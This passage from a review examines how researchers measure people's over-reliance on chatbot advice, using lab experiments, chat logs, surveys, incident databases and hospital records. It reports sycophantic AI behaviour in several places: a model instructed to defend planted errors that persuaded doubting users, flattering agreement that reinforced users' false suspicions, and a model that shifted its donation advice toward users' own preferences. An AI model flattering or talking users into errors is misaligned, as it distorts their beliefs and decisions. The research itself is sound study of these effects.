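People rejected more wrong advice when the answer was highlighted or left out. They also seem to have rejected more right advice, although those differences could be due to chance. A study that tested only wrong advice would therefore have favoured these two methods. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence because the study made several comparisons, and the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates.

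Bo and colleagues call the second score relative self-reliance, but it is broader than Schemmer and colleagues' measure of the same name (RSR) because it also credits people who kept a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. Participants were right on only 36% of the law questions before the advice, so many of the 44% who rejected wrong advice may have kept an answer that was also wrong.

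In the jar task, both scores depend on how far people have to move towards the advice before it counts as reliance. With a cut-off of 1% of the distance, people who saw plain advice followed 91% of good advice and rejected 15% of bad advice. If only adopting the advice almost completely counts as reliance, they followed 47% of good advice and rejected 68% of bad advice. When people's answers are numbers, a researcher can report the scores at several cut-offs, but there is no obvious scale for how far Dana moved towards selling her car.

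Participants also couldn't ask the model anything, so the experiment measured reliance on a chatbot's prose. People who can reply "are you sure?" may behave differently.

### How much of the text survives?

When people use a chatbot to write, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing its text with the user's final version. One measure is the normalised edit distance:

*edit distance = fewest words to insert, delete or replace ÷ words in the longer text*

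A distance of 0 means that the user kept every word. But suppose a chatbot writes "The drug is safe during pregnancy" and a nurse changes it to "The drug is not safe during pregnancy". The nurse added only one of the new sentence's seven words, so the distance is only 0.14, although the two sentences contradict each other. A user who paraphrases the original sentence could score close to 1 while accepting its claim.

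Ibrahim and colleagues also propose scoring similarity of meaning, separately for sentences and whole paragraphs. These scores should detect the paraphrase, and a sentence-level score is more likely to detect the nurse's correction than a score for a long document. But no comparison of texts can show why the user kept a passage, because someone who checks every sentence and finds no mistakes leaves the same text as someone who pastes it unread.

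Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking influence turn by turn in long conversations, partly to see whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. A researcher could ask users for their current view after every reply, but this might affect their behaviour, as asking for an initial answer can.

### Planting errors in the output

Researchers can distinguish careful editors from careless ones by putting known errors into the chatbot's replies and counting how many are left uncorrected. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 77 people from two universities. Participants used a version of GPT-4 to summarise a 700-word scientific article, plan a trip to Copenhagen, and rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. They had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers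 planted 11 errors in the article summary, such as the claim that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particles, and 20 in the travel advice, including false admission prices. They also told the model to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

For the summary and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. This score is easy to interpret when someone submits the chatbot's whole answer, but a participant can also leave out an error without noticing it. Someone who copies half of the summary without checking it might keep five of the 11 errors and look about twice as careful as someone who copies all of it.

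For the ranking task, Liu and colleagues compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose the chatbot's effect ranged from 10 fewer error points to 30 more. Someone the chatbot neither helped nor harmed would score 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. These scores can rank participants within the study, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that someone over-relied a quarter of the time.

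The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. An algorithm grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups in which over-reliance scores were unusually high or low. They describe five patterns:

| Behaviour | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three and sometimes revised them |
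| Reading the task (summary, trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task closely at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to its reply for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

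The link between copying and over-reliance is partly built into the score, because anyone who pastes a paragraph with three errors now has three errors in their text. The other patterns, especially hesitation, are more informative. People who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the error. One participant wrote that after they discussed their disagreement, "it convinced me." A researcher who counted follow-up questions as checking would have seen this as a good sign. However, only nine people hesitated in this way, and the model had instructions not to back down.

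Liu and colleagues hope software could use such patterns to detect over-reliance as it happens, but they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The time limit may also have caused some of the behaviour, since they set the tasks so that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time. Pasting whole paragraphs might also be a sensible way to save time if the chatbot is accurate. The activity log would look the same whether or not the chatbot was accurate, so it can show how people use a chatbot's text but not whether they trust it too much.

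Like RSR, tests with planted errors can't detect under-reliance. Researchers would also have to count how many true and useful statements people delete or change for the worse.

### Clicks on sources and outside searches

Another approach is to record whether people check what the chatbot tells them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In this experiment, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most could read answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers compared how often different groups agreed with the AI, recorded clicks on its sources, and asked people what they had based their answers on. They didn't ask for initial answers because they expected few people to know the facts.

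When the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly than when it expressed no doubt. Further analysis suggested that they had accepted fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. People can therefore rely on the same answer more or less depending on how the chatbot words it, so a record of the answer also needs to include the wording.

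*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many phrases that express certainty or doubt. According to a later review, people in the study could either use a model's answer to a trivia question or look up the answer themselves. They used 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

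Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied in more detail how people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 192 people eight medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People could click on the model's links or search the web in a panel beside the answer, and the researchers logged both. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

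| | No uncertainty shown | Score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Clicked on a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |

Scores for each step greatly reduced checking but hardly changed agreement. Shading on words raised agreement to 73.0%, with no significant fall in checking. A researcher who measured only agreement or only clicks would have missed one of these effects.

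It is less clear that the level of detail caused these differences. The scores for each step appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, while the other groups saw ordinary text with a bar or coloured words. The diagram might have discouraged checking because it looked thorough. One participant who saw it wrote that the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

People can check answers less without over-relying on them more. If the scores had helped people spot the doubtful answers, they could have skipped needless searches and still done well. People who saw the scores checked less but were about as accurate as those who didn't see them, so the experiment gives no sign that checking less hurt their accuracy or that checking more helped the others much. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions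 right, the same as would be expected from guessing.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and relying on it. A person can do any of these without the next. According to its table of 18 studies, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When a warning label leaves reliance unchanged, most of these studies can't show whether people ignored the warning or took it seriously but failed to find the error.

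Clicks record attempts to check an answer, but not checks made outside the interface the researcher is logging, such as a phone call to a pharmacist. People who already know the answer also have no reason to click. To measure whether a check succeeded, researchers need planted errors or an answer key, and a record of whether the person's answer improved afterward.

### Judging reliance by what happens later

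Ibrahim and colleagues suggest focusing less on what the chatbot writes and more on what happens to the user. By their definition, people over-rely if they rely on the chatbot and don't achieve the outcome they wanted. They under-rely if they don't achieve it without relying on the chatbot, but would have if they had relied on it. For a factual question, researchers could check the outcome immediately, but for a plan or a personal decision they might have to wait weeks.

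These definitions can cover tasks with no single correct output, such as writing a job application. But they have the same problem as judging a biopsy by its result, because good advice can end badly. An applicant who follows excellent advice and loses to a stronger candidate would count as over-reliant. The definition of under-reliance avoids part of this problem because it requires that relying on the chatbot would have worked. The definition of over-reliance has no matching condition, so it includes people who would have failed whatever they did. It would be fairer to count only those who would have succeeded another way.

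Researchers can estimate how a chatbot affects people's answers by giving a comparison group no chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten scenarios. Language models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group, who used whatever sources they normally would.

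Giving people access to the models didn't improve results, even though the models did very well alone. The results alone don't show why. Some users may have left out important symptoms, so the model lacked the information it needed. Others may have ignored a correct suggestion, which is under-reliance, or dropped a correct idea for a wrong suggestion, which is over-reliance. These failures have different remedies, and researchers would have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

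### When the chatbot adapts its advice to the user

Moral and personal advice creates a further problem because it may depend on what the user already thinks. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT or another participant, while others decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including advisors.

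People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, ratings predicted behaviour poorly. The study doesn't rule out an effect of the AI, because the figures are compatible with it having reduced donations by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice. The averages also wouldn't show if the AI led some people to give more and others to give less.

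When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's point of view.

This makes the weight of advice ambiguous. Suppose someone plans to give £20, the chatbot suggests £40 and the person settles on £30. They have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. But if the chatbot would have suggested £97 to someone who hadn't revealed a preference, the person has moved only £10 of the £77 between their plan and that suggestion, and the weight is 0.13. If the chatbot simply approves of the £20, the advice matches the plan and the weight is undefined. The AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for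 human advisors. Affirming them may have made people surer of their decision without changing the amount, and the weight of advice wouldn't measure that either.

### Choosing between advisors

Researchers can ask people whose advice they want, instead of measuring whether advice changes a decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* to separate recommendations from reasons, as in Dana's case. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

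Each dilemma came with replies from three AI advisors. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

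Participants chose an advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their preferred decision in 40% of cases. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. People may want a chatbot to show them another side of a question in terms they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some people who cared most about others might still have stayed home to work, so the advice classified as opposite would have matched their own decision.

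The preference also depended on what the advisor would do. Participants considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing how the advisors would handle them. Among those who still chose an advisor, the preference moved 12.9 percentage points towards the one that matched both values and decision, and no advisor was clearly ahead. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them on the same tasks.

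These choices measure whom people would be willing to rely on, but not whether they would follow the advice, since a person might test a decision they have already made by consulting an advisor who disagrees with them.

### Does "over-reliance" still mean anything without a right answer?

Part of a person's reliance on personal advice is easy to measure, because such advice usually contains factual claims. Whether Dana should keep her car depends on her priorities, but a forecast that used-car prices will fall can be checked against what happens. If she accepts a baseless forecast, she has over-relied on that claim in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can judge her final decision right or wrong.

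Researchers can also vary the quality of the reasons a chatbot gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This resembles testing whether people follow right advice more often than wrong advice, except that the test compares good and bad arguments. Someone still has to decide which arguments are bad, which is easier when an argument contradicts itself than when it relies on an unpopular moral principle.

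A person's own later judgment is another possible standard. *Tailored to you* also describes research by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being. This is a reason to doubt the value of the advice, but it doesn't show that people relied on it too much, because they might have felt no better if they had ignored it.

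Researchers can still measure influence without any of these standards. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to accept a job and another 100, chosen at random from the same group, to decline it. If 70 people accept in the first group and 30 in the second, the direction of the advice changed the result by 40 percentage points. That is strong evidence of reliance, but whether it is too much depends on what the people wanted beforehand. People with no preference lose little by letting the chatbot decide, while those who had good reasons to stay in their old job, and dropped them because the chatbot sounded sure, may lose a great deal. Both groups contribute to the same 40 points, so a researcher who wants to call the result over-reliance would need to ask people before the conversation what they preferred, how strongly and why.

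## Why is deference hard to measure in everyday use?

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them advice, choose problems with known solutions, randomly assign the advice and record the final decision. They can rarely do any of this when people use a chatbot in everyday life. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. It recommends paracetamol instead, and she thanks it and closes the window. Maya seems to have deferred to the chatbot, but each piece of information missing from the conversation could lead a researcher to a different mistake.

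### What a chat log leaves out

Without a record of the user's answer before seeing the AI's advice, a researcher can mistake agreement for influence. For example, a user who avoids ibuprofen after a chatbot advises against it may have remembered her doctor's warning and only wanted to confirm it, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. The log could look the same if she had been about to take ibuprofen and the chatbot changed her mind.

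Without a known right answer, good judgement can look like over-reliance. Suppose users of one chatbot dispute 5% of its answers and users of another dispute 20%. If the first chatbot makes a quarter as many mistakes, its users may seem too trusting when they are judging its answers just as well. Often there is no right answer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), only 12 of 50 responses from people's conversations with language models contained factual claims. The conversations were mostly about recommendations, feelings, or political and moral questions. Nine of the 12 factual responses included at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author.

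Without a record of the final decision, a researcher can wrongly conclude that a user who didn't question the advice didn't check it. Maya, for example, may have phoned a pharmacist after closing the chat window. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, faced this problem in *The AI Fluency Index*, a study of 9,830 conversations. When Claude produced something like code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts within the conversation. Perhaps people check less when work looks polished, but Anthropic points out that users may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which the researchers couldn't see.

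Finally, users choose when to ask a chatbot and what to ask, so a difference between users or tasks can look like an effect of the AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 27,000 transcripts and found that skilled users experienced more failures than novices. The skilled users attempted harder tasks, and their failures were easier to see because they questioned the answers, so the finding doesn't mean that skill makes the results worse. Novices more often had conversations that appeared to succeed but didn't. A company that judged its chatbot by visible failures would therefore overestimate how well it served novices.

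### A field study without initial answers

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by studying real work on problems with known answers. Zheng, Hao and colleagues did this in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023. For half an hour in their weekly study sessions, students worked on quiz problems with ChatGPT instead of their usual human study partners. The researchers analysed 315 conversations from 182 students. Each conversation was about one problem in a subject such as physics or economics, and teaching assistants graded the final answers.

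The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each ChatGPT reply was correct, whether it addressed the student's question and whether the student followed it. They didn't use initial answers, because a student who is still learning may not have one.

| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, quiz answer right | Followed, quiz answer wrong | Not followed, quiz answer right | Not followed, quiz answer wrong |
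|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students followed ChatGPT in 62% of the conversations where it was correct and relevant (131 of 212) and in 54% of those where it was wrong (30 of 56). With so few wrong replies, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little evidence that students could tell good advice from bad.

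Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. They note that more students ignored good advice and failed (46) than followed wrong advice and failed (13). But ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice. When the advice was good, students ignored it and failed in 22% of conversations. When it was wrong, they followed it and failed in 23%. The difference in the counts comes from ChatGPT's accuracy and doesn't show whether students trusted it too much.

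The researchers call the 65 successes in the first row appropriate reliance, but without the students' initial answers, it is also unclear how many came from students who already knew the answer.

It is also hard to tell what counts as following advice. In one published example, ChatGPT gave a student the formula for a change in entropy, which is heat divided by temperature. The student should have divided 100 by 293, the temperature in kelvin, but divided it by 20, apparently because they left the temperature in Celsius. The researchers put this conversation in a category for students who followed good advice and still failed, yet they wrote that the student did not follow the advice. Either description is defensible, since the student used the formula but made a mistake in applying it. GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, but the test covered fewer than 30 conversations.

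### Why laboratory rates don't carry over

Everyday records are incomplete, and a rate of over-reliance measured in an experiment may not hold elsewhere, partly because of who takes part. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

Using novices is realistic in one respect, because people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about. But unlike Maya, a paid participant didn't choose the question and doesn't have to live with the answer. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for a right answer. A rate measured in a task that pays a few cents may therefore overstate how often people would accept wrong advice about their own medicine.

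Seven of the 22 experiments also simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers decide when the advice will be wrong, but the errors they invent may be easier or harder to notice than those a real system makes.

Advice also tends to be wrong far more often in experiments than in ordinary use. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on when people fact-check a chatbot, only half the answers each participant saw were correct. The same was true in the hotel-review experiment and Yan's study of trainee teachers. How much harm a given behaviour does depends greatly on how common errors are.

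Suppose that people give up a right answer for wrong advice 30% of the time, and that they would have been right alone in half of the cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 500 of 1,000 questions, they start with the right answer on 250 of those and give it up on 75. If it is wrong on only 20, they start with the right answer on 10 and give it up on 3. The rate is 30% in both situations, but the second produces one twenty-fifth as many of these mistakes.

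The 30% may also change. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who learned the right answers as they went along followed a reliable advisor more readily than an unreliable one. Users of a chatbot that is nearly always right have good reason to stop checking its answers. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how often people follow wrong advice in everyday life, but underestimate how likely they are to follow it when they receive it.

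### Ten useful cases in a thousand

When errors are rare, even complete records contain few cases that can show whether people resist wrong advice. If a chatbot gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 98% are right, only 20 are wrong. If the user would have been right without advice in half of those 20 cases, ten remain for calculating relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right answers that people keep despite wrong advice.

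The standard error of a share *p* based on *n* independent cases is

*standard error* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a true rate of 50% and ten cases, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 10), or about 16 percentage points. A researcher who saw the user keep five of the ten right answers could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 19% and 81%. The table shows how the problem grows as AI improves.

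| Share of advice that is right | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors where the user alone would be right | Standard error of RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 3 points |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 7 points |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 16 points |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 22 points |

If the advice is 98% right, reducing the standard error to five percentage points would take 100 useful cases, which means collecting 10,000 pieces of advice. The number needed may be even higher, because AI errors often fall on hard questions, where the user is also likely to be wrong. If the user alone would be right on only one error in ten, 1,000 pieces of advice would provide two useful cases.

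Under-reliance is much easier to measure under these conditions. If the user would be wrong without help on 30% of the 980 questions that the chatbot gets right, there are 294 chances to see whether they accept good advice, and the standard error is about three percentage points. As the AI gets more accurate, this estimate becomes more precise, but researchers have fewer chances to see whether people resist bad advice, so they can measure that less precisely.

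Measuring over-reliance also requires someone to identify the AI's errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a fact-checker catches all 20 but also rejects 2% of the correct answers. That adds about 20 false alarms, so about half of the answers marked wrong are correct. Users who sensibly followed those correct answers would be counted as over-reliant.

How rare errors are depends on what counts as an error. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found at least one error, by its own standard, in most of the factual responses it checked. Counting every slightly inexact number would give researchers more cases to study, but following advice with a trivial error does little harm.

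### How often users visibly question an answer

Chat logs are more useful for the narrower question of how often users openly doubt what a chatbot tells them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an AI's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded.

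A language model sorted the user's messages into four groups. One human coder, who couldn't see the model's labels, then reviewed 650 of them.

| Label | What the user does | Labels the coder agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Proceeds without a visible check or objection | 81% |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | 89% |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes another | 92% |
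| Not qualifying | Doesn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation | 92% |

Of the 489,283 messages, 368,644 qualified as replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

For the other 71.3%, "accepting" means only that the user's next message contains no visible doubt, so we can't infer that the user deferred to the AI. The user may have looked the answer up in another window, known it already, or decided to ignore it and ask about something else. Biswas and Lin say that you can't tell from a log whether someone checked privately or didn't check at all.

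Questioning an answer doesn't show good judgement either, because the user may be rejecting good advice. Biswas and Lin didn't test whether the AI or the user was right.

The study also leaves out every answer the user didn't reply to. This excludes the last answer in a conversation like Maya's, which may well be the one the user acts on. That answer is left out whether the user stopped because they were satisfied or because they gave up.

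In the review of the labels, the coder disagreed with 19% of the "accepting" labels, but the published results don't show what the correct labels were. Some of those replies may have contained doubts that the model missed, and others may not have qualified. Depending on how the mistakes in all four groups are distributed, the true share of qualifying replies with visible doubt could be from about 29% to 44%, so the reported 28.7% is more likely too low than too high.

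That range assumes the coder was right. Biswas and Lin had no second coder, so they can't say how often two people would agree on the line between checking and challenging. They also reviewed only samples of messages that the model had already put in each group, so their review doesn't show how many checks or challenges the model missed.

Conversations also varied widely around the average. Among those with at least five qualifying replies, the most sceptical tenth had visible doubt in at least about 71% of replies. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0% of conversations) than when they wanted writing help (5.2%).

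These differences can make one doubt seem to cause another. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. But when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the difference fell to −2.9 points, though it was slightly positive in longer conversations. Most of the original gap therefore arose because users questioned answers more often throughout some conversations than others.

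Without random assignment, it is also hard to learn what prompts people to check answers. Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer that contained a web address, but the link may not have been the reason. They may already have been sceptical and asked for a source, or the AI may have supplied links mainly on disputed topics. Only 1.33% of qualifying answers contained links, whereas 31.9% seemed to invoke research, experts or some other authority. The saved records may also omit sources that some users saw on their screens.

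### Asking people whether they check

Surveys and interviews can reveal checks that take place outside the chat. For *How people check Claude's work* (2026), Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask 129 people who had signed up for its courses how they checked Claude's work. Of these, 51% described comparing the output with something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, another person or a second AI. A chat log would miss most of these checks.

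The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at using AI, and most used it every day, so the 51% doesn't show how common such checks are in general. They also gave 18 substantial accounts of errors they had missed at first. But people can only describe errors they eventually discovered, so interviews leave out the ones they never noticed.

A broader survey suggests that many people believe they check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people matched to the US population. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. Habits may have changed since the survey in May 2025, as AI has become more accurate.

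This 75% is a share of people, while Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is a share of replies, so the two figures don't conflict. If everyone checked one answer in ten, 100% of people would say they check at least sometimes, but 90% of answers would go unchecked. To estimate how often people check, survey questions would need to be about a particular recent answer, or a fixed number of them.

People's answers also depend on the wording. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants leaned towards agreeing that they often double-check AI responses (average rating 3.41), but were close to neutral on a statement that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false (3.12). Some people may agree with both because they check often, but only when an answer looks wrong. Such checks would catch few of the plausible errors that chatbots tend to make.

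The same survey found that 38.9% of people double-check when the subject is high-stakes. If that is accurate, the answers people leave unchecked tend to be less important, and an overall rate of checking would make people look more careless than they are. But self-reports can also overstate checking, since people may remember the times they checked more easily than the times they didn't, or may want to seem careful.

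### Looking for harm in real conversations

Researchers can look for the harm that deference might do instead of asking whether people defer too often. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They use the term for cases where an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

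They distinguish deference from disempowerment. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice defers to the doctor but may get exactly what they want. Someone may also be disempowered without deferring, if they come to hold false beliefs because a chatbot agreed with suspicions they already had. In the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, this kind of flattering agreement was more common than the AI making things up. A measure of whether people change their minds to match the AI would miss these cases.

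A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a user asks Claude for the exact wording of a break-up message, there is some potential for them to act against their values, whether or not they send it. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

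Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds. A person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and one who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it's false. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but these would be especially hard to detect because people may not notice that their values have shifted.

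False alarms could push the figures the other way. If the classifier, a language model, wrongly found an adopted false belief in one in 5,000 conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.02%, over 40% of the reported figure. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a rating of "moderate" would pass this test even if the human chose "mild". They also found some clear mistakes. For example, when the model looked for users who treated Claude as a master, it flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master".

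User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. They also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't attribute the rise to any particular version of Claude.

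### Why incident reports give no rate

Some cases of over-reliance become public because they cause obvious harm. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for such cases among 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures involving AI. They gave each incident's title and description to three language models and counted the incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. They found 147 cases, or 11%.

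Their definition covered more than following wrong advice. It included trusting an AI without checking it, harm from a lack of human supervision, and the use of AI as the only decision-maker. An incident could count even if nobody had received any advice, such as when a company let an automated system reject customers with no human review. The definition excluded fraud and cases where a person didn't know they were dealing with AI-generated content.

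One of the researchers checked the labels by reading 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each classified 37 as over-reliance, but only 26 incidents were in both groups. The models flagged 11 that the researcher rejected and missed 11 that the researcher had flagged.

In the check, the models had missed 11 of the 63 incidents they left unflagged. They left 1,192 unflagged in the full database. If they missed cases at the same rate there, they overlooked about 200, and the true total would be roughly 310 instead of 147. This estimate is very rough. The researchers also say they drew 50 flagged and 50 unflagged incidents for the check, but their results show 37 flagged incidents. They recommend a larger sample and more human raters before anyone uses the labels to do more than describe trends.

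Even perfect labels wouldn't provide a rate of over-reliance, because the database doesn't record how often people used AI without incident. Suppose reports of over-reliance tripled while AI use grew tenfold. Reports per use would have fallen by 70%, but a chart of incidents would show a steep rise. The share of incidents that involve over-reliance can also mislead, because it can fall just because reports of something else, such as deepfakes, increase.

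Reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, tracing it to an AI and considering it worth reporting. A fabricated reference in a published document is easy to trace, but a person who takes a worse job on a chatbot's advice may never find out that it was worse. Under-reliance is even less likely to appear in reports. If a patient ignored a chatbot's correct warning and fell ill, probably nobody would report it as an AI incident.

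Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evidence on over-reliance is scarce because good measures are lacking, so the scarcity shouldn't reassure anyone. This is a reasonable case for better measurement, but without good measures, the existing records also can't establish that over-reliance is common.

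## What can courts, hospitals and other workplaces show?

Unlike chat logs, the records of courts, hospitals and public agencies often show what someone decided after seeing an algorithm's advice, and sometimes whether the decision was right. A hospital may store the AI's reading of a scan, the radiologist's diagnosis and the results of later scans. Professionals also make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, with real consequences, so their behaviour is a better guide to ordinary work than that of paid volunteers. The records usually don't show what the professional would have decided without the AI, but researchers have found several ways to estimate it.

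### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to calculate from workplace records is the override rate:

*override rate = decisions against the recommendation ÷ all decisions with a recommendation*

The override rate is one minus the agreement fraction, so it has the same weaknesses. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) studied an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Its radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. But each found a clot in only about one scan in ten, so they would have agreed on about 81% even if their findings had been unrelated. Separating the AI's two answers is more informative. Radiologists overrode the AI in 3% of cases where it found no clot and in 16% where it found one.

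Radiologists overrode the AI on 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, in which case their reliance became more appropriate. They may also have become less careful, or more worried about being blamed for missing a clot the AI had found. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. It would help to know how often radiologists diagnosed such clots before they had the AI, but its developer supplied readings only for scans taken after it was installed.

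The same override rate can also come from different behaviour. The hospital's software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, which is a rough sign of whether they looked at them. One group did this for about 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both agreed with 81% of the AI's flags. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was checking it closely.

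Professionals may also have good reasons to override a recommendation. For example, a bail judge may know that a defendant has threatened a witness, while the algorithm uses only age and criminal record. Other decisions to follow or override a recommendation have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again hardly changed.

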